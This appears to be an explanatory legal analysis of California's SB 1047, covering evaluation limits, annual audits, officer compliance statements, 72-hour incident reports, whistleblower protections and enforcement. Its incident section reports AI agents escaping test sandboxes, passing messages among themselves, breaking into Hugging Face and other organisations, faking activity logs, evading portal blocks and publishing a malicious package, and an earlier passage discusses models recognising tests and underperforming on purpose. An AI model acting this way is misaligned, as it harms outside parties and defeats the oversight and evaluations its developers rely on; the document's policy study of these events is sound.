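Internal and public use also carry different risks. A company's own engineers are much less likely than strangers to ask a model for help making a nerve agent, but they are more likely to trust it and give it passwords and valuable code. A model that is safe enough to sell as a chatbot might not be safe enough to run a company's training clusters unattended, and the assessment would have had to consider the company's intended use.

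### What an evaluation cannot show

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, partly because the model may succeed only rarely. A model that fails all 100 independent attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts and recognize a success would expect about 30 successes.

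The testers may also have missed a capability because their methods weren't good enough to reveal it. People keep finding better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods after a release, so a model that fails at a task with the testers' methods may succeed with someone else's six months later. The testers can leave a safety margin for this, but they can't know how large it should be.

A newer problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Researchers have found that leading models can often tell test material from ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse at a dangerous task. An autonomous agent's good behaviour in an artificial test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with real passwords. Developers can make tests more realistic and can fine-tune a model on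 a task to bring out abilities it may be hiding, but neither method proves that nothing remains hidden.

This objection was strongest against the early drafts, which let a developer escape most duties only by ruling out a hazardous capability. The enrolled text would have required a developer to carry out a sensible assessment and take reasonable care over safeguards. A developer would not have broken those duties merely because good tests missed a hidden ability. But relying only on a test that researchers had already shown was easy for models to recognize might well have been careless.

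That reply doesn't fully answer the objection as it applies to the ban, because the ban does not mention care. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that no existing test could reveal. The developer has not broken the ban if "risk" means the chance of harm as a careful developer would see it at the time, but has broken it, with no way of knowing, if "risk" means the danger that was really there. The bill does not settle which meaning applies. The first is more natural, because a risk is usually a judgment from the available evidence, and courts in negligence cases try not to judge with hindsight.

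Weak tests do not make a release safer. In a later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that waiting for stronger evidence of risk could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities. A developer that distrusts its tests can first release the model to a small group of users, monitor what they do and widen access gradually, so that it can still withdraw the model if the tests missed something.

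## Annual audits and signed statements of compliance

Under the duties described so far, the developer would have tested its own model and judged its own safeguards, but two other duties would have exposed that judgment to other people. Starting January 1, 2026, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer would also have had to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General.

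### What the auditor would have examined

The California Legislature's enrolled text calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section", meaning section 22603, which contains the developer's duties from cybersecurity to incident reports. The audit would not have covered the employee protections in section 22607.

The auditor would have had access to any unredacted materials the work required, including the full protocol and the test records. The bill sets no security standard for auditors, so a sensible developer would have let them read the most dangerous test material only on its own premises.

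The audit report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply
- any noncompliance the auditor had identified, with recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for compliance
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

"Empowerment" goes beyond the duty to put senior people in charge, because a company might appoint a head of safety whom its product managers routinely overrule. An auditor could have asked whether that person had ever tried to delay a launch and what happened when they did.

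The developer would have had to publish the report, send the redacted copy to the Attorney General, who could have asked for the full one, and keep the unredacted report for the same period as the protocol. The developer, not the auditor, would have made the redactions, on the same three grounds as for the protocol. The following year's auditor could have checked them, because the redaction rules are part of section 22603, but until then only the Attorney General could have compared the two versions.

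The bill requires the developer to "retain" an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit or publishing the report. A company could have signed a contract in December 2026 and published its first report well into 2027.

An audit report that found noncompliance would not have stopped the developer from selling its model, and the auditor's recommendations would not have been binding. But the developer could not have redacted a finding just because it was embarrassing, so the public would normally have learned of any noncompliance, and the Attorney General could have used the finding in court. A developer that ignored a recommendation and then had the failure the auditor warned about would have struggled to show that it took reasonable care.

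### Compliance and safety

Auditors under the bill would mainly have checked whether the developer had done what the law and its own protocol required. Their role would have been similar to that of a financial auditor, who checks whether a company's accounts are accurate, not whether the company is a good investment.

For the protocol that promised three outside virologists 40 hours each with the model, the auditor would have checked the contracts and time logs. If one virologist had stopped after 25 hours, the audit report would have had to list the 15-hour shortfall, even if the virologist had run out of things to try. If all three had worked their full hours but missed a dangerous ability, the auditor might have found nothing wrong.

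Section 22603 also contains the duties of reasonable care and the ban on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. An auditor can't fully assess compliance with the ban without forming a view of the risk. On a broad reading, the auditor would have had to judge whether 120 hours was enough and whether the model was safe to sell. On a narrow reading, the auditor would have reviewed how the developer reached its own conclusion and reported any gaps.

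The list of what the audit report must contain favours the narrow reading, since it refers to the developer's "steps to comply". The access rule also favours it, because it covers "materials", which most naturally means documents, and the bill gives the auditor no express right to run the model. Even if a test record was detailed enough for an auditor to replicate the test, the auditor could still have needed the developer's permission to do so. The first auditors would probably have taken the narrow reading, and a buyer would have been mistaken to treat a clean report as proof that a model was safe.

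### How the audit became compulsory

| Version | Role of outside auditors | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Before the June committee amendments | "Optional" state accreditation for auditors, with no compulsory audit | None |
| June 18 (committee amendments) | Certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before use or release | January 1, 2028 |
| July 3 | Annual independent audit | January 1, 2028 |
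| August 22 and enrolled | Annual independent audit under binding state rules, with a published report | January 1, 2026 |

In June, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection kept the accreditation process but made third-party auditing mandatory. Their summary also lists third-party audits as one way a developer would ensure that it followed its protocol. These audits apparently would not have been delayed until 2028.

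Plural Policy's copy of the official July digest has the annual audits starting in 2028, so legislators moved the start two years earlier in August. Calvin's overview of the August amendments doesn't mention that change, but it explains that the Frontier Model Division would only have issued nonbinding guidance for auditors. Under the amended bill, the Government Operations Agency would instead write binding regulations to protect the integrity and independence of audits.

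Because of the earlier date, the first audits would have begun a year before January 1, 2027, the deadline for the auditors' rules. Under the July timetable, they would have begun a year after that deadline. The agency could have issued the rules early, but the board that had to approve them would not have had its members until January 2026, when the audits were due to begin.

During that first year, two auditors could both have followed the statute and produced very different reports, one after checking every promise in the protocol and the other after checking a sample. Until the agency issued regulations, no auditor could have been fined for violating them. A cautious developer might have hired its auditor early in 2026 to show good faith, while a less cautious one could have waited until December, hoping to see the rules first.

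### Drafting errors in the audit provisions

Paragraph (7) of subdivision (e) forbids an auditor from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the report. The penalty clause, however, refers to an auditor's violation of paragraph (6), which requires the developer to publish the report and imposes no duty that an auditor could violate.

The same mismatch appears in the California Legislature's August 22 text. Penalties for auditors were added that month, and the August 22 amendments don't appear to have changed the clauses involved, so the error probably dates from August 19. Perhaps someone inserted a paragraph into the list and forgot to update the reference.

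The choice of paragraph cited in the penalty clause would have made little difference, because the clause also covers any auditor who "intentionally or with reckless disregard" violates a provision of subdivision (e) other than paragraph (6). An auditor who knowingly misrepresented a material fact would surely have violated paragraph (7) intentionally, so the fines, which could reach $10 million for related violations, would have applied anyway. An auditor who overlooked a missing test through carelessness, but not recklessness, would not have been fined under either citation.

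Subdivision (e) contains a second wrong reference. It requires auditors to follow regulations issued under section 11547.6(d) of the Government Code, which concerns the compute thresholds. The audit rules are in section 11547.6(e), which expressly applies them to these audits, so a court could easily have corrected the mistake.

### Who could have done the work

Probably no organization was fully ready to do these audits in 2026. Unlike financial auditors, who need a licence and follow detailed professional standards, auditors of frontier AI had no comparable licence or agreed method. The closest established practice was certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, which Anthropic obtained in January 2025. This certification concerns a company's management processes and would not have established whether the company had taken reasonable care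 to prevent a mass-casualty attack.

Specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research had tested frontier models by agreement with their developers. They knew how to look for dangerous abilities, but an audit under the bill would also have required someone to examine contracts, access logs and lines of authority. Accounting firms do this routinely but mostly lack the technical knowledge. A joint team could probably have done the audit. Only a handful of companies would have needed one, so it would have been harder to find auditors with the right expertise than to find enough of them.

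Having few potential clients would have made it harder for auditors to stay independent. Each developer would have chosen its auditor, presumably paid for the audit, and been free to hire someone else the next year. If there were five developers, an auditor that lost one as a client over a critical report would lose as much as a fifth of the market. Financial auditing has the same weakness, but a large accounting firm has thousands of clients, so losing one matters less.

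SB 1047 does not define "third-party" or "independent". A cloud company that owned a large share of a developer would be a separate company, but it could hardly judge independently whether the developer's main product should stay on sale. The bill left such conflicts of interest to the agency's regulations, so in 2026 the word "independent" would have been the only rule against them. A court would probably have rejected an auditor with a large investment in the developer. It is less clear whether a court would have accepted an auditor that also sold safety testing to the developer, and so had to audit its own tests.

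### The officer's statement

The chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer would have had to sign the statement of compliance. A head of safety ranking below the chief technology officer could not have signed it, so responsibility would have fallen to someone with authority over all of the company's technical work.

The statement had to include three things:

- an assessment of the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or materially enable, with the outcome of the assessment the developer made before use or release
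- an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms
- a description of how the signing officer verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, any testing done to support the statement, and contact details for outsiders whose work the officer relied on

In the first part, the developer in the biological example would have reported how much the model, with its refusals removed, had helped untrained volunteers. In the second, it would have given the estimate of a 0.1 per cent annual chance of an attack and explained how uncertain that estimate was. In the third, the officer might have said that she had read the full trial results and the accounts of both successful attacks on the safeguards, and named the specialists who carried them out.

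The third part of the statement would have made it harder for an officer to sign without reading, because one who had seen only a two-page summary would have had to say so or lie. The bill required a statement "of compliance" but did not specify what an officer should do if the company had not complied. She could not truthfully have signed an unqualified statement. The honest course would have been to disclose the failure and say what the company was doing about it, which would have given the Attorney General initial evidence for a case.

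The first statement of compliance would have been due within 30 days of a model's first use or release, probably before any audit of the released model was finished. Later statements would have been due annually, and the officer signing them could have relied on the auditor's work. The bill would not have required the officer to wait for the audit or respond to it. But if an audit in June found a missing safeguard, a December statement that the company had complied would have been hard to defend unless the company had fixed the problem.

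The bill would have required annual statements only while the model, or a derivative the developer controlled, remained in commercial or public use or available for such use. The audit duty had no such limit and applied to "a developer of a covered model", which, read literally, includes a company that has withdrawn its only covered model or never released it. The company that gave its engineers an agent in March and withdrew it ten days later would have owed one statement and then, apparently, an audit every year. A court or the agency would probably have found a way to end the audits once there was nothing left to examine.

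The bill does not require anyone to publish statements of compliance. It exempts protocols and audit reports from the California Public Records Act, but not the statements. A journalist could therefore have requested one, although the Attorney General might have withheld it under the act's general exemptions. Lawyers would have kept possible disclosure in mind when drafting the statement's section on how the protocol might fail.

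Under versions of the bill before August, developers would have sent these documents, then called certifications, to the Frontier Model Division. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the division would have reviewed them every year and charged a fee for each submission. Under the final bill, developers would have sent them to the Attorney General without a fee, and the Attorney General would not have been required to read them.

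### Perjury and false statements

Until the August amendments, the certifications were also made under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California means willfully stating as true something material that one knows to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. But the Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement they know to be false. An officer asked to certify a poorly understood model would have had some reason for alarm, though careful wording would have removed most of the risk.

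Calvin writes that the amended bill "imposes no new criminal liability" and that the statements conform with existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency. He doesn't name a statute, but the most likely one is section 115 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office. A court might not have treated a statement of compliance as an instrument, so the amendment replaced a clear criminal penalty with a less certain one.

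Removing the penalty of perjury would have mattered most for the officer's description of how she verified compliance, and little for most of the statement's contents. Prosecutors could rarely prove that an officer did not believe her own estimate that a model has a 0.1 per cent annual chance of enabling an attack, because such an estimate is an opinion. They could much more easily prove that she had never opened a report she claimed to have read. A false statement would still have broken the civil duty to file a proper one, and the Attorney General could have sued the company over it.

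### Later audit laws

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, the same start date SB 1047 had before August. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding third-party assessments to SB 53, following an expert working group's recommendations, but the enacted law does not require audits.

California's AB 1405, signed in 2026, instead sets up a register of AI auditors. An early version of the bill covered audits required by state statute, which would have included SB 1047's. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 1405*, the bill as it stood in 2025 required auditors to describe their procedures in enough detail for others to judge them against industry best practice. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that the bill also barred auditors from having any financial interest in the audited company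 except their fee. SB 1047 left that rule to regulations that might not have been in place when the first audits began.

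## Incident reports within 72 hours and protection for employees

Audits and signed statements would have reached the state only once a year. For anything more urgent, the bill relied on incident reports from developers and disclosures by their employees.

### What counted as an incident

A developer had to tell the Attorney General about each "artificial intelligence safety incident". The California Legislature defined this as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through one of four routes:

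- a covered model or derivative autonomously doing something other than what a user requested
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit changes to the model
- unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm

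A developer would have had to report an event on this list only if it also raised the risk of a disaster. Suppose an engineer copies a model's weights to a personal laptop, and security staff recover it an hour later with the disk still encrypted. That is misappropriation, but nobody could show that it made a disaster more likely. If the laptop had vanished with the disk unencrypted, the developer would probably have had to report the incident.

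The word "demonstrably" requires proof that the risk increased, but the bill sets no minimum size for the increase. In practice, very small increases would not count, because nobody could demonstrate that the annual chance of an attack had risen from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent. Some events also reveal a danger without adding to it. If testers find that a model can design a toxin, the model was just as dangerous before the test. That finding belongs in the pre-release assessment and, on the natural reading, is not an incident.

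The reporting duty would have covered the original model and any derivatives the developer controlled. A company that published its weights would not have had to report what others did with downloaded copies. It would not have had to report the publication either, since a deliberate publication is not an "inadvertent release". Unlike the ban on unreasonable risk, the reporting duty had no exception for training or evaluation, which matters for the events of 2026.

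The April 16 text counted theft of weights and critical failures of controls as incidents even if they did not increase any risk. Its only risk condition was on the first route, which required the model's behaviour to materially increase the risk of someone using a hazardous capability. The enrolled text applied a risk condition to all four routes. But the April text excluded thefts and control failures affecting models with a limited duty exemption. The enrolled text removed both the exemption and this exclusion. The final bill would therefore have required fewer kinds of report, but from every developer of a covered model.

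The April rule was easier to apply quickly, because a company usually knows that someone has stolen its weights well before it knows what the thief can do with them. Under the final text, the company would have had to judge the change in risk within three days, while it still had little information.

### When the clock started, and what the report had to contain

The 72 hours would have started when the developer learned of the incident, or learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. A developer would usually have learned such facts before confirming the incident, so a cautious company would have counted from then. Developers could not have put off the deadline until their investigations were complete, but the facts would have had to support a belief that the event had increased the risk, as well as that it had happened.

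The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. California's Civil Code generally treats a company as knowing what its employees know and should pass on, so the 72-hour period could have started before any executive heard of the problem.

The April text had also required a report "in the most expedient time possible", with 72 hours as the outer limit. Developers would have reported to the Frontier Model Division in a manner it prescribed, and the division would have published the reports in anonymized form. The enrolled text directed reports to the Attorney General instead, and it dropped the prescribed manner of reporting and the publication requirement. It does not specify what a report must contain or require a follow-up, so a two-line email might have been enough. Like the signed statements, incident reports had no exemption from the Public Records Act, but the Attorney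 General could probably have withheld many of them as investigation records.

A developer would not have had to warn the victim of an incident, and would not have faced a civil penalty for a late report if the delay did no harm.

### Three events of 2026

The table shows when the 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen for three well-documented events, assuming each was a reportable incident. The dates for the first and third events come from the companies' own accounts.

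| Event | What the developer knew, and when | End of 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Late May: a team sees agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet | Around the end of May |
| | July 5: staff open a security incident after an outage | July 8 |
| | July 19: an alert leads staff to start stopping the test runs | July 22 |
| | July 20: staff connect the activity to Hugging Face | July 23 |
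| OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal | An unspecified day in August | September 3 at the latest |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | July 23: transcripts suggest that a model reached the internet | July 26 |
| | July 24: staff identify all three break-ins | July 27 |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped their test environment, which was meant to have no internet access. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a very hard test of hacking ability. The agents exploited unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, used it as a message board, and reached the internet through it. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they gained administrator-level access to several clusters and collected credentials.

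It is uncertain whether a covered model was involved. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", but has not given the training compute of either. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21. The attack would have involved a covered model if either of the two was covered, or if the research model was a lightly modified version of a covered one. A high-ranking model is not necessarily covered, since GPT-5 probably fell short of the compute threshold.

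If a covered model was involved, the attack fits two of the four routes. The sandbox, the sealed environment in which the agents worked, clearly suffered a critical failure. The agents' behaviour also probably went beyond any user's request, which is the first route. OpenAI could have argued that it had asked them to hack, and that they were only looking for the answers. But if a request covered every method a model used to fulfil it, the first route would hardly ever apply to an agent with a task. The Institute for Law & AI likewise describes the attack as seemingly performed without express human instruction. The second route would have applied if the agents had reached any model's weights, but OpenAI does not report that they did.

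The risk condition is more debatable. The agents sought test answers and obtained only limited private data, which is far less serious than mass casualties or $500 million of damage. But many companies run models and code that they download from Hugging Face, so anyone holding its production credentials might have been able to tamper with files used elsewhere. A large group of agents held such credentials for days with no human directing them. That probably increased the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI's description of the episode as a "warning shot" would have helped the Attorney General argue that it did. A court could still have found the connection too remote.

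Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, given the several grounds for requiring a report. He may well be right, but the reporting duty depends on training compute, which nobody outside OpenAI can confirm.

If the 72 hours began on either of the later dates, OpenAI was fast enough, because it announced its involvement on July 21, a day before the earlier of the two deadlines. The announcement was a blog post rather than a report to the Attorney General, but sending him a copy would probably have been enough. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Before then, OpenAI had evidence of agents misbehaving on its own network but may not have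 known the full extent of the attack.

The earlier dates would have been much more awkward for the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments. The team that noticed the message board in late May knew of no break-in at another company, and it would have been hard to justify believing, on those facts alone, that the risk of catastrophe had increased. By July 5, however, other staff had found that agents could give themselves administrator access to the package server. The leaders handling that problem did not know about the message board.

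The Attorney General could have argued that the company as a whole knew enough by then. If so, the report would have been due on July 8, two days before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI would have replied that nobody had yet connected the facts, so no one in the company held the reasonable belief that the bill required. The bill's wording slightly favours the state, because the test is whether the facts were "sufficient to establish" such a belief. Even a timely report might not have prevented the attack, since the Attorney General had no duty to respond.

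Public evidence on this question comes largely from OpenAI. According to Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined only the period from June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to investigate how well the company responded.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around repeated blocks on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files, and that investigators were still checking a claim that it wrote files to an internal server. The portal holds aggregated data and no individual medical histories or bank details (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

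OpenAI has described the model only as internal, so it is again unclear whether the bill would have covered it. The first route fits, because OpenAI accepts that its models took actions it did not intend. The third is less certain, because the blocks that failed belonged to the Australian government and the bill doesn't specify whose controls it means.

The incident probably did not meet the risk condition. Reading health statistics without permission does little to make mass casualties more likely, and the bill's definition of critical infrastructure covers only effects in California. The agent's persistent evasion of blocks is worrying evidence about the model, but it does not show that the incident increased the danger. The case for a report will be stronger if investigators confirm that the agent could write to government servers.

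If a report had been due, it would have been late. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* dates OpenAI's discovery to August, without giving a day. Even if staff found the activity on August 31, the 72 hours would have ended on September 3, a week before OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at the Australian agency. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", but the bill's reasonable-belief trigger would have allowed only a short time for that. SB 1047 would not have directly helped the Australians, because the report would have gone to the California government.

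OpenAI has since published a voluntary framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", which calls for a first notice as soon as possible but sets no fixed deadline.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, Irregular. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did. The earliest incidents dated from April.

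The three models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model. Anthropic gives no training compute for any of them, so coverage would have been a separate open question for each. So would the risk:

- Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognizing in its reasoning that the target was real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software in the Python language. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it stole.
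- The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The first route is weaker here than in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic had told the models to attack a target and set no limits on where they could look, so much of what they did was arguably at a user's request. The third route fits better. Anthropic has nearly conceded that its controls failed, because it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. A court would probably not have accepted the argument that a control nobody had switched on did not "fail".

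Only the Mythos 5 incident has much chance of meeting the risk condition. Malicious code in a public registry can spread to machines its author never considered, and in 2017 a malicious update to Ukrainian accounting software caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. But this package was built to win a hacking exercise, and PyPI's security systems removed it. The bill would probably not have required a report, though a cautious company would have sent one.

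Anthropic's deadline would have been July 26, a Sunday, if the first suspicious transcripts were enough to start the 72-hour clock, or July 27 if the clock started when staff had identified all three break-ins. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organizations on July 27, so it could have met the later deadline with little extra effort. The delay from April to July would not have violated this duty, because the clock depended on what the developer knew. Whether Anthropic should have looked at the transcripts sooner would have been a question of reasonable care.

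### The deadlines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The limit is 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The standard deadline is longer than SB 1047's 72 hours, but that difference matters less than how SB 53 defines an incident. Most of the definition requires actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. A state official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

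KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the part of the definition about models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, and only to evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. Mission Local notes, in describing METR's findings, that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, so there was at least an argument for a report. The state would still have had to accept that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

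SB 53 has a second reporting channel that SB 1047 lacked. Large developers must send the state's emergency office, Cal OES, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. After the July attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

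New York's amended RAISE Act returns to a 72-hour deadline, but it largely follows SB 53's definitions, so the shorter deadline may not produce many more reports.

### What employees could tell the state

The 72-hour duty would have depended on the company recognizing an incident and admitting it. Section 22607 would have let the state hear from employees too. Developers of covered models, and their contractors and subcontractors, could not have prevented employees, even through confidentiality clauses in employment contracts, from giving certain information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws. They also could not have retaliated against an employee for doing so, for example by firing them.

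The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking section 22603 or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground would have applied even if the employer had broken no law and the model was not a covered model.

California already protected employees who reported suspected violations of the law, but this was little help to someone worried about a model that no law prohibited. Current and former OpenAI employees raised this problem in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter and presented the bill as strengthening companies' weak obligations to share what they knew about risks. In April, the bill had protected only reports of noncompliance made to the Attorney General.

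The wider protection would have bound only developers of covered models and their contractors, so it would not have protected an engineer at a start-up with only small models, even if those models were dangerous. It also would not have protected disclosures to journalists, Congress or the public.

"Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisors who worked on the risk of critical harm. A virologist hired for two weeks to test a model would have qualified. An employee harmed by a violation could have asked a court for temporary relief, such as reinstatement while the case continued. The clause granting this right refers to violations of "this subdivision", which contains no prohibitions, but a court would surely have read it as referring to the previous subdivision.

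The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint, or sent it to the governor, without the employee's consent if they decided that this would serve the public interest. They would have had to remove confidential information and anything likely to endanger the public before publishing it.

### The anonymous internal channel

Developers would also have needed a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports, which could cover more than the protected disclosures to the state. Employees could have used it if they believed in good faith that the developer had broken section 22603 or any other law, made misleading statements about its protocol, or failed to tell employees about known risks. Contractors' employees working on covered models could have used it on the same terms.

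The developer would have had to give monthly updates to the person who made a disclosure, covering its investigation and any action it had taken. To do that without learning the person's identity, it would have needed something like a website where people log in with a case number. It would also have had to keep the records for seven years and share each disclosure, at least quarterly, with the officers and directors not implicated in it.

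A quarterly schedule is slow for this kind of problem. If a member of the OpenAI team that saw the message board in late May had used such a channel, the company could have complied by telling its directors in late August, six weeks after the attack. The employee could have reported directly to the Attorney General, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the company was violating its duties or that the model posed an unreasonable risk.

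A developer could have told employees about these rights by displaying a notice at every workplace, giving it to new employees and periodically sending it to remote ones. It could instead have sent every employee a written notice each year and obtained their acknowledgement. Either method would have created a presumption that the developer had met its duty to inform them.

SB 53 still requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, but its specific protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a package server and notices strange messages on it might not qualify, whereas SB 1047 would have given that engineer the same protection as the head of safety.

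## Enforcement by the Attorney General

Only the Attorney General could have sued under the bill, not district attorneys, city attorneys or victims. An earlier version would also have let the Labor Commissioner sue, according to the digest on Plural Policy. Because the bill used the word "may," nobody could have forced the Attorney General to sue over a violation.

### Penalties for developers

SB 1047 would have allowed civil penalties (fines paid to the state) against developers only for violations that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 per cent of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for any later violation.

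For the $140 million run discussed earlier, those limits are $14 million and $42 million. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations at the same price per operation costs $700 million, so its limits are $70 million and $210 million. All four limits are well below the $500 million of damage in the definition of critical harm. At that price, the 30 per cent limit would reach $500 million for a run of about 1.2 × 10^27 operations.

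A violation could have led to a penalty even if the harm was much smaller than a critical harm, because the clause sets no minimum. If a developer's violation led an agent to wipe a customer's $5,000 server, the limit would still have been $14 million. A court would not have imposed anything close to that, because the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005) that penalties must be in proportion to the defendant's blame and the harm done. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came nowhere near causing mass casualties, but they collected credentials, which might count as misappropriating property. The Attorney General would still have had to show that a covered model was involved and that a violation, such as careless monitoring, led to the theft.

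The clause leaves several other points open:

- It does not explain how to count violations. A developer that released a dangerous model without assessing it or adding safeguards would have broken three rules at once. One court might have called that a single violation, with a limit of $14 million. Another might have found one first violation and two later ones, with a combined limit of $98 million.
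- It does not settle the cost of a model that someone made by fine-tuning. Company B in the earlier example spent $60 million turning A's model into a new covered model, so 10 per cent of its own spending is $6 million. If A's original run counts as well, at $280 million, the limit is $34 million.
- The start date of January 1, 2026 comes at the end of the list of harms, and grammatically it could apply only to the last item, imminent risks. In that case a violation that killed someone in 2025 would have carried a penalty. A year's grace for every kind of harm is the more sensible reading.

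The bill sets no deadline for suing. California's general limit for penalties owed to the state is one year, so the Attorney General would have had to sue fairly quickly after a disaster. The penalties would have gone into a special fund that helps pay for the office's litigation.

### Orders that needed no harm

The enrolled text also lists "injunctive or declaratory relief", without making it conditional on harm. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Calvin said the August amendments brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury, meaning harm that money can't repair. He called this standard high but reachable.

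The bar may have been lower than that for the state. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), when a government body seeks a preliminary injunction under a law that expressly provides for injunctions, and will probably win its case, the court presumes that the public would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. A developer ordered to publish a document could hardly show such harm, but one ordered to withdraw its main product might.

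A declaratory judgment settles what the law requires without ordering anyone to act. For example, it could have resolved whether spending $200,000 to fine-tune a model creates a derivative. California courts issue these judgments only where a real dispute exists, so the Attorney General could not have sought one about a hypothetical model.

### Damages, punitive damages and legal fees

California's Civil Code allows damages only as compensation for harm that someone has suffered or is certain to suffer, although Section 22606 lists damages without mentioning harm. Damages have no fixed limit, so they would matter far more than the penalties after a large disaster. If a careless developer's model materially enabled a $700 million attack on the power grid, full damages would be 50 times the $14 million limit on a first penalty.

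The bill's final text does not make clear whose losses the Attorney General could have claimed. The April text referred to damages for "persons aggrieved", but the final text dropped those words. The state could presumably have recovered for damage to its own property. Claiming on behalf of thousands of private victims would have been harder, because the bill has no procedure for identifying or paying them.

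The bill would have allowed punitive damages under section 3294(a) of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. A vice-president who read that a model's safeguards had failed, hid the report and released the model to meet a deadline might well meet that standard. Subdivision (b) generally allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrong or approved it. The bill didn't cite subdivision (b) but left other laws in force, so this requirement would probably have applied.

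California courts award punitive damages only where the defendant has caused a real injury, and they take the defendant's wealth into account. The US Supreme Court set a rough upper limit in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), holding that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. The bill would have let the Attorney General recover reasonable attorney's fees from a developer that lost, but it gave no such right to a developer that won. Because the fees did not depend on harm, they would have been the most likely expense for a developer that lost a case over a harmless violation.

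### A developer that published nothing and hurt nobody

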